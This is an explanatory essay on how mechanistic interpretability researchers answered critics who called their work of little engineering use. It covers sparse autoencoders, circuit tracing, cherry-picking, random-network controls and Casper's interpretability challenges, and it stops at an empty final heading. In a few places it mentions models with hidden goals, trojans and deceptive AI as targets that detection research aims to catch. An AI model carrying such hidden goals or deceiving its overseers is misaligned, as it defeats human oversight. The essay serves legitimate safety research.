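# How interpretability researchers answered the charge that their work was of little engineering use

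## What circuit research is and what engineers held against it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal parts. A language model such as Claude or GPT acquires its abilities in training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. No programmer writes the procedures it carries out. Developers can inspect every intermediate number (an activation) that the model computes while answering a question, but these numbers are not labelled with what they represent. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's ambition as a complete account of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, and stress that safety strongly motivates the work. A model can pass every test its developers think of and still have a flaw, or conceivably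 a goal, that shows only in untested circumstances, but someone who could understand the model's internals might still find it.

Interest in the field surged in 2022. That year and the next, several critics, including some interpretability researchers, complained that engineers had got very little out of it.

### One prompt, taken apart

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed them with "Austin". It may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, or it may have inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. Both routes lead to the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from the output alone which one the model used.

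If the model's reasoning does pass through Texas, something inside the model should represent Texas. Researchers call this a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The activations at one point in the network are a long list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. "Texas" would be one direction in that space, and the model represents Texas more strongly the further the arrow extends in that direction.

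Most neurons don't stand for a single feature, which makes networks harder to interpret. Bereska and Gavves describe a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

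Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the packing. An SAE is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates the activation vector *x* by a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction in the dictionary and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current text. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher would hope to see a short list of features (Dallas, capital, Texas) instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers choose the labels themselves after reading passages of text on which a feature is active. Training does not guarantee that a feature will be meaningful to people, or that the model computes with the same units as the dictionary. Lindsey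 and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It replaces some of the model's own layers, so researchers can trace how features in one layer feed features in the next.

A linear probe, by contrast, tests for a concept the researcher has already chosen. To look for a representation of Texas, a researcher would collect some prompts that involve Texas and some that don't, record the model's activations on each, and train a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets. Probes take little compute, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that a probe can succeed even though the model never uses the information the probe detects.

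Researchers have to interfere with a model to learn what it uses. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change the model's behaviour. One simple method is to take the average activations on prompts about California, subtract the average on prompts about Texas, and add the difference to the activations while the model processes the Dallas prompt. Neither probes nor steering vectors require an SAE or a worked-out circuit, so they later became the obvious alternatives to methods that do.

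### From hypothesis to test

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey and colleagues proposed one for the Dallas prompt by building an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the edges are the influences of one feature on another. They pruned the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. This left a chain in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". There was also a shortcut alongside this chain, so both of the original guesses were partly right.

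At this stage the circuit was only a hypothesis, because the graph described the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the team tested it in the model itself. Researchers usually do this by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. The team fixed its labels and groupings before measuring anything, then forced each group of features in turn to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is harsher than switching it off. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When it suppressed the group that promotes saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

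They then replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate Texas step helps to produce the original answer, because an answer stored whole should not change so neatly with the state. But the test covers only one prompt, so it does not show how often the model reasons this way about geography. The work is also slow. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

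The critics of 2022 and 2023 had earlier, smaller studies in mind. A typical one is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model gets this right about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's, and sorted them into seven classes. These include "name-mover" heads, which produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one.

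Wang and colleagues graded their explanation on three criteria. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit alone does the task as the full model does, completeness whether it includes every part the model uses for the task, and minimality whether it excludes parts the task doesn't need. The scores supported the circuit but also revealed gaps in it, as the researchers acknowledged.

### The critics

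Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and judged the state of the field "largely unproductive". Their judgment covered much more than circuits. Much of the literature they reviewed concerned image classifiers, and they called mechanistic interpretability in particular an ambitious but potentially very valuable goal. They judged methods by the needs of an engineer who has to diagnose and repair a model. They treated an explanation that merely looked plausible as a hypothesis, and they credited a method if it helped someone construct inputs that fool a network, edit the network with a predictable result, or reverse-engineer what it does.

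Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey and then a doctoral student at MIT, directed the complaint at the AI safety community. His *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), twelve posts that began on 9 February, opened with the claim that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", though he admitted in the next line that the wording was bait. In an interview with Daniel Filan that year, Casper gave three reasons for putting engineering first. He said that powerful systems might arrive soon, that a push toward engineering would restore some balance because most interpretability work in AI safety was already basic science, and that practical applications show whether a field is making progress, while exploration alone does not.

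Later in the sequence, Casper said that the circuit research of the people he criticised was valuable and had been foundational to his own thinking. He thanked Chris Olah, whose earlier articles had started much of this line of work, and Neel Nanda, another of the field's best-known researchers, for discussing the critique with him. Nanda had caught a mistake in an earlier draft. Casper also admitted that he had led his own papers with the most favourable examples.

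Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023, criticised the reasons for doing interpretability research at all. It began as a critique of a list of twenty such reasons that Nanda had compiled, and grew into a much longer post. Segerie warned readers that he had erred on the side of making claims that were too strong. He too thanked Nanda for feedback, as well as Casper and Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the GPT-2 study that the post describes as no help against deceptive AI.

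Between them the critics made five charges:

- Researchers cherry-picked, showing the neurons and circuits that came out clearly and leaving readers to guess about the rest.
- They worked in toy settings, on small models or on tasks that a programmer could solve in a few lines.
- Their explanations covered too little of what the model did, even on the task under study.
- The field had no accepted benchmarks, so each team picked its own measure of success.
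- Researchers seldom compared a new method with a strong baseline, meaning the simpler or standard method that it must beat to show that it adds something.

The complaint about coverage came mainly from Segerie and commenters on his post. The other four came from the survey or Casper's sequence. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a more recent position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, still reports "mounting concern" that much of the research has had no practical impact.

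### Who answered, and in what way

Two industry teams had the most criticism to answer because they did so much of the work. One is Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes Olah as well as Lindsey and most of the other people behind the Dallas study. The other is Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

Others replied from outside those companies. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, debated Segerie in public in September 2023, and the transcript is titled *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, an academic at Stanford, describes the reactions to his field that he was used to, which ranged from scepticism to dismissal. The company Goodfire re-tested Anthropic's method on a mechanism that was already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.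 Potts and Goodfire were not entirely independent of Anthropic, since by Potts's account Anthropic and Goodfire jointly organised the meeting for which he wrote.

The critics and defenders of circuit research overlapped and sometimes worked together. Redwood Research identified the GPT-2 circuit and also developed causal scrubbing, a way of testing how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. In his opening post, Casper cited a Redwood training programme as one of the efforts to draw more people into interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood replied that too much effort might already be going into the field, and he guessed that Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the GPT-2 study, roughly agreed. Six months later, in the comments on Segerie's post, Greenblatt himself made the charges of cherry-picking and poor coverage. In 2025, Casper, Nanda, Bushnaq and Lindsey co-wrote *Open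 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with its lead authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai.

Because people's positions are so fluid, it is more useful to sort the replies than the people. Researchers can concede a charge in words, for example by admitting in a paper's limitations section that the examples are hand-picked. They can change their practice and start reporting random samples or running the simple baseline. Or they can reject the standard behind the charge and argue that their work should not be judged at this stage by its usefulness to engineers.

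One paper can do more than one of these. Lindsey and colleagues concede in writing that the cases they highlight are successes and a biased sample. In practice, they fix labels before running the interventions. But they also maintain that qualitative investigation is the best way to judge a method, much as people value a microscope for the discoveries it makes possible. An engineer who shares Casper's view would not accept that.

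Each kind of reply has to be assessed with different evidence. Conceding a criticism in words is easy, so the evidence that a concession mattered is what the same researchers did next. A change of practice is easier to observe but harder to explain, because a team may adopt a baseline or a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its critics. If researchers reject practical usefulness as the standard, an experiment can show that a tool failed at a practical task, but not that the task was the right thing to measure.

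## Cherry-picked examples

Casper argued that a network's neurons and weights can be combined into far more candidate circuits than anyone could check, and that some will look meaningful by chance. A coherent story about one circuit is therefore weak evidence if researchers search through many and publish the clearest without accounting for how many they tried. Casper also argued that a field that judges methods by their best examples will develop methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety depends on the average or worst case.

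As a remedy, Räuker and colleagues had proposed in their survey that researchers explain neurons and subtasks chosen at random, or by someone trying to make the method fail, and say plainly when a method worked only in limited cases. They also suspected that some of a network's computations are naturally easier for people to understand than others. If so, hand-picked examples would favour methods that can explain only the easier ones.

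### The clearest neurons

Casper took his examples from two articles by Chris Olah and co-authors about image classifiers. The earlier one, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how to draw a picture of what a neuron responds to. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the neuron more active. Casper compared the article's cover images with visualisations he had picked at random from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection, and the random ones were much harder to describe. The comparison was loose because his random images came from a deep layer of a different network. Olah's team had also published visualisations for every channel (a group of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the image) and labelled one set of pictures as hand-picked.

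One neuron discussed in the article responds to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers showed visualisations of it alongside photographs from the dataset that activated it. Casper asked why anyone needed the visualisations if the photographs were there to check them.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had already compared visualisations with photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed ten people reference images for a channel, either visualisations or photographs that strongly activated it. The participants then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that also activated the channel. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right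 73% of the time with a single photograph and 65% with a single visualisation.

Casper cited this result, but another result from the same study doesn't support his argument. Borowski and colleagues compared channels that Olah's team had picked as especially interpretable with channels chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The task was also easy by design, since one of the two new photographs activated the channel very strongly and the other hardly at all. Still, this is the most direct check of whether the hand-picked channels were unrepresentative, and it produced little evidence that they were.

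A reader of Casper's post defended visualisations with the 2017 article's argument that photographs show what goes along with a neuron's activity, whereas a visualisation contains only what the optimisation added to make the neuron fire. In the article's example, a neuron's simplest visualisation resembles the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several visualisations that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Casper accepted that visualisations can add to photographs, and said he had never heard anyone claim that photographs were simply better. He still thought the researchers should have relied less on intuition and more on tests with a task. The experiment in Tübingen doesn't settle that disagreement, because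 someone can predict which of two photographs activates a channel without knowing whether the cause is the dog or its fur.

### Counting the attempts

In the second article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) moved from neurons to circuits. They described a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Casper complained that they had picked a few circuits out of very many, without correcting for the number of hypotheses, and then told a story about each.

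The worry is statistical, because a test that wrongly passes one neuron in twenty will pass about fifty out of a thousand neurons that have nothing to do with the concept in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the best-known demonstration of this problem. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many small regions at once. The paper reports a similar experiment on a language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the untrained model's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive. The researchers again deliberately left out the correction, and did not expect the correlations to survive it.

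The correction is harder to specify for a curve detector, since the evidence isn't a single test with a known error rate. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Visualisations of the neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons respond to curves the researchers drew, but not strongly to straight lines. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. The researchers could identify a method for finding curves in the incoming weights, and later neurons for circles and spirals used the detectors as expected. They also set weights by hand according to their theory and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

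Luck is a poor explanation for all of that evidence, and Casper himself called the later, fuller study of these neurons thorough. But the seven arguments concern one family of neurons, so we can learn very little from them about how many others would pass the same examination. Networks often contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and an engineer would want to know how common these are. Olah and colleagues warned that their essay might give "an overly rosy picture" because of such neurons.

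### One neuron, three readings

Researchers who choose neurons at random still select the text they show the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model by the usual method of finding the ten sentences that most activate a neuron and looking for what they have in common. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and recounted events, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

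They called this an interpretability illusion, meaning that a reading of a neuron looks consistent on one dataset and fails on another. Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that activated a neuron most or a random draw. For randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences, compared with 14% of the random draws. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space. So the patterns were there, but they gave no reason to think that the neuron was a special unit of meaning.

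Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. BERT places sentences with similar content close together, and sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore come from a cluster with a shared theme, and which cluster depends on the dataset. The researchers advised testing each interpretation on several datasets.

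Some later work followed the advice but could not rule out the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for instance, a study of how neurons and attention heads interact, used text from many sources but acknowledged that a neuron's top examples might still all come from one of them.

### When a striking example is enough

In March 2024, Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn defended the use of examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argued that interpretability is too young a science to rely on summary statistics, because nobody yet knows which quantities are worth measuring, and a precise number can still fail to track the property a researcher cares about. Their own team, for example, had tried a new way of training SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and saw that the numbers were misleading.

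They proposed using the "signal of structure" in place of statistical significance. This is a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's observation of cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. The cells would have been a real discovery even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never reported them. They think the same is true of the weights between curve detectors.

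This is a good answer to one version of the charge. One convincing case is enough to show that a certain mechanism exists, however long it took to find. But Casper was mostly asking how well a method works in general. The number of failed attempts matters a great deal for that, because a method that rarely works is a poor tool in practice.

The interpretability illusion is also a problem for the defence, since the song questions and the dates looked like structure too. Olah and Jermyn's rule for such cases is that the structure must not have come from some other source. They point out that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produce impressive pictures that mostly copy the image itself. In BERT's case the other source was the dataset, and researchers needed a second dataset to discover this. A researcher who relies on striking examples therefore still needs controls,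 and Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingely easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

### Sampling, blinding and a success rate

Their own team had by then changed how it reported results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and looked closely at a few of the 4,096 features in one dictionary, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. They said outright that they had cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyze, and then examined how interpretable the rest were.

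Jermyn, as a blinded annotator, scored 162 features and neurons. For each one he saw text from eleven bands covering its whole range of activity, not just the text that activated it most. The team did this to avoid a weakness of its earlier work, because a neuron that seems to have one meaning when it is most active can have several when it is less active. Even for the Arabic feature, 98% of the text was in Arabic script when the feature was strongly active, but only 25% was when it was barely active. The median feature scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it.

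Hand-scoring is slow, so the team also had Claude write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. Claude did much better on features than on neurons. In a related test, it had to say which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The findings call for caution because the annotator was one of the paper's authors, the model was tiny, and the team left out 460 features that were never or almost never active. But readers can see what the team left out and can browse every feature in the dictionary, in random order if they like. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, independent researchers scored the first 40 to 150 features in each dictionary so that nobody could choose the good ones.

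Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* looked for features that fail. The team had noticed that a feature would often activate on one piece of text but not on another when its label applied equally to both. A "flower" feature, for example, might activate on one kind of flower but not another. In one test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or a beached whale. If a feature activates on only one of them, Claude has to predict which, using examples of other text that activates the feature. In a second test, Claude sees examples for a randomly selected pair of features and has to decide which of the two a new passage would activate.

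Anthropic wrote that these tests capture only one notion of interpretability and are too coarse to rank the better kinds of SAE. The team had also selected the measures themselves. It considered many and kept three that improved as the SAE's training loss improved, because earlier experiments had persuaded it that a lower loss means better features. This is a sensible way to discard noisy measures, but measures chosen this way cannot test whether a lower loss does mean better features.

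In work on circuits, the main change was that researchers began to report how often their methods failed. Lindsey and colleagues, whose Dallas example opened this account, reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found evidence of the model planning its rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. They present their cases as existence proofs and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

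The one-quarter success rate is the sort of number that Casper found missing from the earlier papers, but it is rough. The team says the rate is hard to quantify, and it both chose the prompts and judged which results were "satisfying". Someone else using other prompts might get a tenth or a half. A success also means only that the researchers learned something interesting, which could be a small part of what the model was doing.

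### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues published *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which suggested that random sampling was not enough either. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature.

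In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so by this measure their features were about equally interpretable. But a random network has learned nothing about language, so its features can't be evidence of learned concepts. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The measure could therefore be used to detect meaningless features, but not to determine whether a feature's meaning came from the model or from the text.

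Critics of SAEs compared the finding to the dead salmon. Defenders correctly replied that Anthropic had run this control in its first SAE paper. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on it. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to odd subsets of computer code or mathematical text that the team could not interpret. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. They also found that forcing a feature to a high value could make the model write the matching kind of text. An SAE learns only from a model's activations, not from how the model uses them afterwards, so this effect could not have come from the dataset alone.

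The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues cite the earlier control, and in their smallest models they too found that random networks scored lower, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also measured how many different words each feature responds to. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stand for more abstract ideas, while features in random models stay tied to one word or a few. "It activates on this word" is about the easiest explanation to write and check, so a dictionary full of such features gets a high score. They conclude that some features of trained models clearly reflect learning but that a high average score does not show this, and they recommend that researchers routinely run the random version for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the worry to the SAE itself,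 reporting only modest losses on several standard measures when part of it stays random.

This supports what Räuker and colleagues feared in 2022, though perhaps not in the way they expected. They thought hand-picked examples would favour methods that explain only simple things. An average over randomly chosen features can also favour such methods, if simple features are the ones that score well.

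*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the problem goes beyond SAEs, since linear probes and methods for finding circuits can also return plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends comparing every finding with what the same method finds in a randomised network, and calls even that a minimal test. A large network may contain several separate mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits that both pass the comparison, and still disagree about how the model works.

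Selection is now a smaller problem for claims about features than for claims about circuits. A language model can score thousands of features with little effort, so researchers have little excuse for showing only the good ones, and the remaining problem is how to interpret the scores. A circuit still takes hours of skilled work, and researchers still choose which ones to present. They could draw a hundred prompts at random, write down beforehand what would count as success, and publish all hundred outcomes, much as psychologists began to register their studies in advance after many of their findings failed to replicate. They would still have to decide what kind of prompt to sample, and the critics thought that researchers had made that choice, too, with good results in mind.

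## Toy models and hand-picked tasks

Casper complained that researchers kept explaining networks that did tasks a person could have programmed. A person can describe what a curve detector does, or how to pick the right name out of a sentence, without examining the network, so the researcher knows roughly what mechanism to look for. Casper thought researchers wouldn't have this advantage in the cases that matter, because people train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. He expected the serious failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are hard to guess. He also noted that researchers didn't say in their papers why they had picked their tasks, and he suspected that some had in effect tried tasks until one worked.

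The word "toy" covers three separate objections. A small model may lack mechanisms that large ones have. A simple task makes the mechanism easy to guess. And if researchers choose their own tasks, nobody learns how often their methods would fail on someone else's. The GPT-2 study of names was open to all three objections. The Dallas prompt was also simple and hand-picked, but it was run on a model in commercial use.

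### Two networks with secret rules

In February 2023 Casper designed a test in which researchers could not choose the task. He published two small trained networks and challenged readers to work out the rule he had used to label the training data. He admitted that the problems were still toys, but wrote that, as far as he knew, a solution would be the first time AI safety researchers had explained how a network does a task they had not picked themselves. He and Nanda put up $1,500 for charity.

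Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both that May, after starting at a hackathon. Each basic solution took them about 24 working hours, and Heimersheim spent a few more days on tests.

One of the networks sorted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes that did not correspond to particular digits. It classified about 96% of test images correctly. To label the images, Casper had chosen a picture of a "1" and measured every other image's L1 distance from it, which is the sum of the differences between corresponding pixels. Images very close to the picture or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. He gave solvers the picture as a hint, but did not tell them how he had used it.

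Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the activations of the 200-neuron layer just before the output along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the arms. The pair then made feature visualisations for all 200 neurons and saw mostly two kinds of picture, a "1" and something like its photographic negative. The hint picture was the furthest point on one arm, and its negative lay in the direction of the other. So the network labelled an image 1 if it resembled either the "1" or its negative.

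They wrote this as a formula. If *x* is the image and *c* the hint picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula sums *x*(*c* − ½) over all the pixels and gives 0 if the total falls within a middle band. It matched the network's own labels on 96.2% of images. The formula is nearly the same as Casper's rule, because when every pixel of *c* is pure black or white, the L1 distance between *x* and *c* equals a constant minus twice this total, so a middle band of totals corresponds to a middle band of distances.

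They then tested the explanation on the network. By their account, 48 neurons detected the "1", 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing. When they ablated the 31, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative and almost as well as before on those resembling the "1". Their first attempt had failed because they set the neurons to zero, which was above their normal resting level and so switched them partly on. Causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged.

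*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, which Casper published that June, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted the hint, however, because one person had used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. The image challenge is therefore good evidence that researchers can explain a mechanism they did not pick, but weaker evidence that they needed to look inside the model to discover the rule.

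### The asterisk

The other network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper had made the rule awkward on purpose. It keeps a score, starting from zero:

- Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
- Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
- Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
- Add 5.5 if the score is now below −3 and *y* is less than 133 − *x*.

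The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, the labels form regions with curved edges, crossed by irregular horizontal bars. Casper trained the network on half of the pairs, and it labeled about 97% of the rest correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network hardly used its layer of attention heads. When they froze the attention at its average values, the network was still right on 92.7% of all pairs, compared with 98.6% normally. With attention frozen, the activations after this layer were just a vector that depended on *x* plus a vector that depended on *y*. Only two directions of these activations mattered much for the answer. The network answered 1 when the activations passed a threshold along both directions, and its last layers did little more than check this condition.

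Each direction amounts to two look-up tables, one for *x* and one for *y*, with an entry for every number. Four tables of 114 entries were enough to reproduce more than nine-tenths of the grid. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no square roots or remainders in them. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the grid in compressed form and used neighbouring pairs to fill in those it had not seen. If so, nobody could recover Casper's formula from the network, because it was not there.

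Casper had asked for the formula, so he marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk. He could have withheld the prize, but he thought the solution was thorough and left little room for improvement. Others who tried the challenges had told him they were stuck, and he had expected both to take longer to solve. He still wanted to know why the network made its mistakes near the curved edges when it had learned the irregular bars so well.

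Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing formula as a failure, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect Casper's formula to help them predict its behaviour better. Casper agreed that it was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, but he thought it undermined one of the hopes behind the field. Nanda had earlier shown that a similar small transformer, trained to add numbers modulo 113, had learned a neat method based on trigonometry. Casper worried that studies of hand-picked tasks like this one had persuaded people that networks generally contain tidy programs. He argued that if networks mostly interpolate instead, we should expect very little progress in thoroughly explaining large models on tasks that nobody hand-picked. He was also less hopeful about "microscope AI", the idea of learning new facts about the world by studying a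 network trained on it, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had understood their network well and still could not state the rule behind its data.

One network is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, especially when the rule is so contrived. Training on half a table of labels does little to push a network toward that particular formula, whereas text is full of regularities that a language model could exploit with something more like a procedure.

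The network may also have done more than interpolate. *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, published by another entrant in July 2023, argues that it contained a coherent algorithm. Each row of the grid is a single colour or changes colour once or twice. The entrant found neurons that paint a whole row one colour, and others that paint it from the left or right edge. Four such neurons, deliberately chosen from 1,024, were enough to match the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. The network gave its usual answer on 92.9% of pairs with all eight attention heads frozen, and on 97.1% with one particular head left working. The entrant suggested that the network might have learned the row patterns as a real algorithm and interpolated only the points where the colour changes.

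Casper found the case compelling and remarked that the two analyses described the same process fairly differently. Nobody could be certain which was right, because Casper knew how he had labelled the data but not what the network had learned to do with it. In his June review, he looked forward to tests in which researchers had built in the answer, such as networks with hidden triggers for bad behaviour ("trojans") or transformers compiled from a known program.

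### The case for toy problems

A reader objected to Casper's call for future challenges to avoid toy problems, arguing that they need fewer resources, so more people can work on them, and that they let a researcher deal with one difficulty at a time. New methods rarely work well enough at first to justify spending a lot of resources on them, and researchers can drop the ones that fail on bigger models. Another reader had told Casper earlier that many toy problems in science led to theories of real-world ones. Researchers learned a great deal about genetics, for instance, from peas and fruit flies.

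Casper did not dispute the history. He had already written that researchers should "absolutely" play with toy models, but that such work should not take up most of the field's effort, and he wanted researchers to be able to say how it might lead to something practical. But he doubted that the comparison with other sciences holds. In his view, the hard part of explaining a network is coming up with the right hypothesis, which a person can do unaided on a toy task. He compared such work to writing simple search and addition algorithms by hand and calling this progress towards computers that write their own programs. He added that toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and that he had seen no clear trend in that direction in six years of circuit research.

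One of Casper's proposed remedies was to automate the search for hypotheses. A third reader thought this was too demanding, and suggested that human labour should instead grow very slowly, or not at all, with the size of the network. This seems a better test than whether the first experiments used a small model. By this test, SAEs, whose features a language model can label, have done better than circuits.

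SAEs are also the field's best example of toy work that led to results on large models. Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in tiny artificial networks in 2022 and trained SAEs on a one-layer language model in 2023. In May 2024 they reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticizes SAEs in other respects but counts it as a success that nothing broke when researchers scaled them to frontier models.

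The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments dealt with the complaint about small models, but Casper still objected to the choice of tasks. He thought the experiments were still "under a streetlight", like the man in the joke who looks for his keys where the light is best. He would have preferred an experiment that started from a predetermined list of changes to the model and tested whether the method could make them. Potts has conceded a similar point, and urges his colleagues to work on problems that matter, not only on toy problems that illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will find a use for it.

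### DeepMind changes its defaults

In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind advised researchers exploring without a fixed question to start in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that probably resembles future systems in important ways. The team's examples include models that reason at length before answering, and deception or cheating by models already in use. The advice was part of a wider move from complete reverse-engineering to specific safety problems.

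The Google DeepMind team leaves toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms off the list. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. The team considers all three kinds so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that a researcher can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It thinks great projects are possible with them, but it expects researchers who use them to make a more convincing case for their goal and for the task that will measure progress.

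This default excludes the model in which Wang and colleagues found their circuit for names, and much of the other work that Casper had criticised. It also excludes model organisms, although the same document recommends giving a model a hidden goal and asking researchers to find it. In that kind of test, the planted goal supplies the known answer that Casper's transformer challenge lacked. But a researcher who is only exploring such a model may find something that is there because of the way somebody planted the flaw.

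This step goes further than Casper's request for a smaller share of toy work, but the critics deserve only part of the credit. Although Google DeepMind acknowledges the influence of many other people, its main reasons are that newer models behave in ways worth studying directly and that ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress.

### Back to small networks

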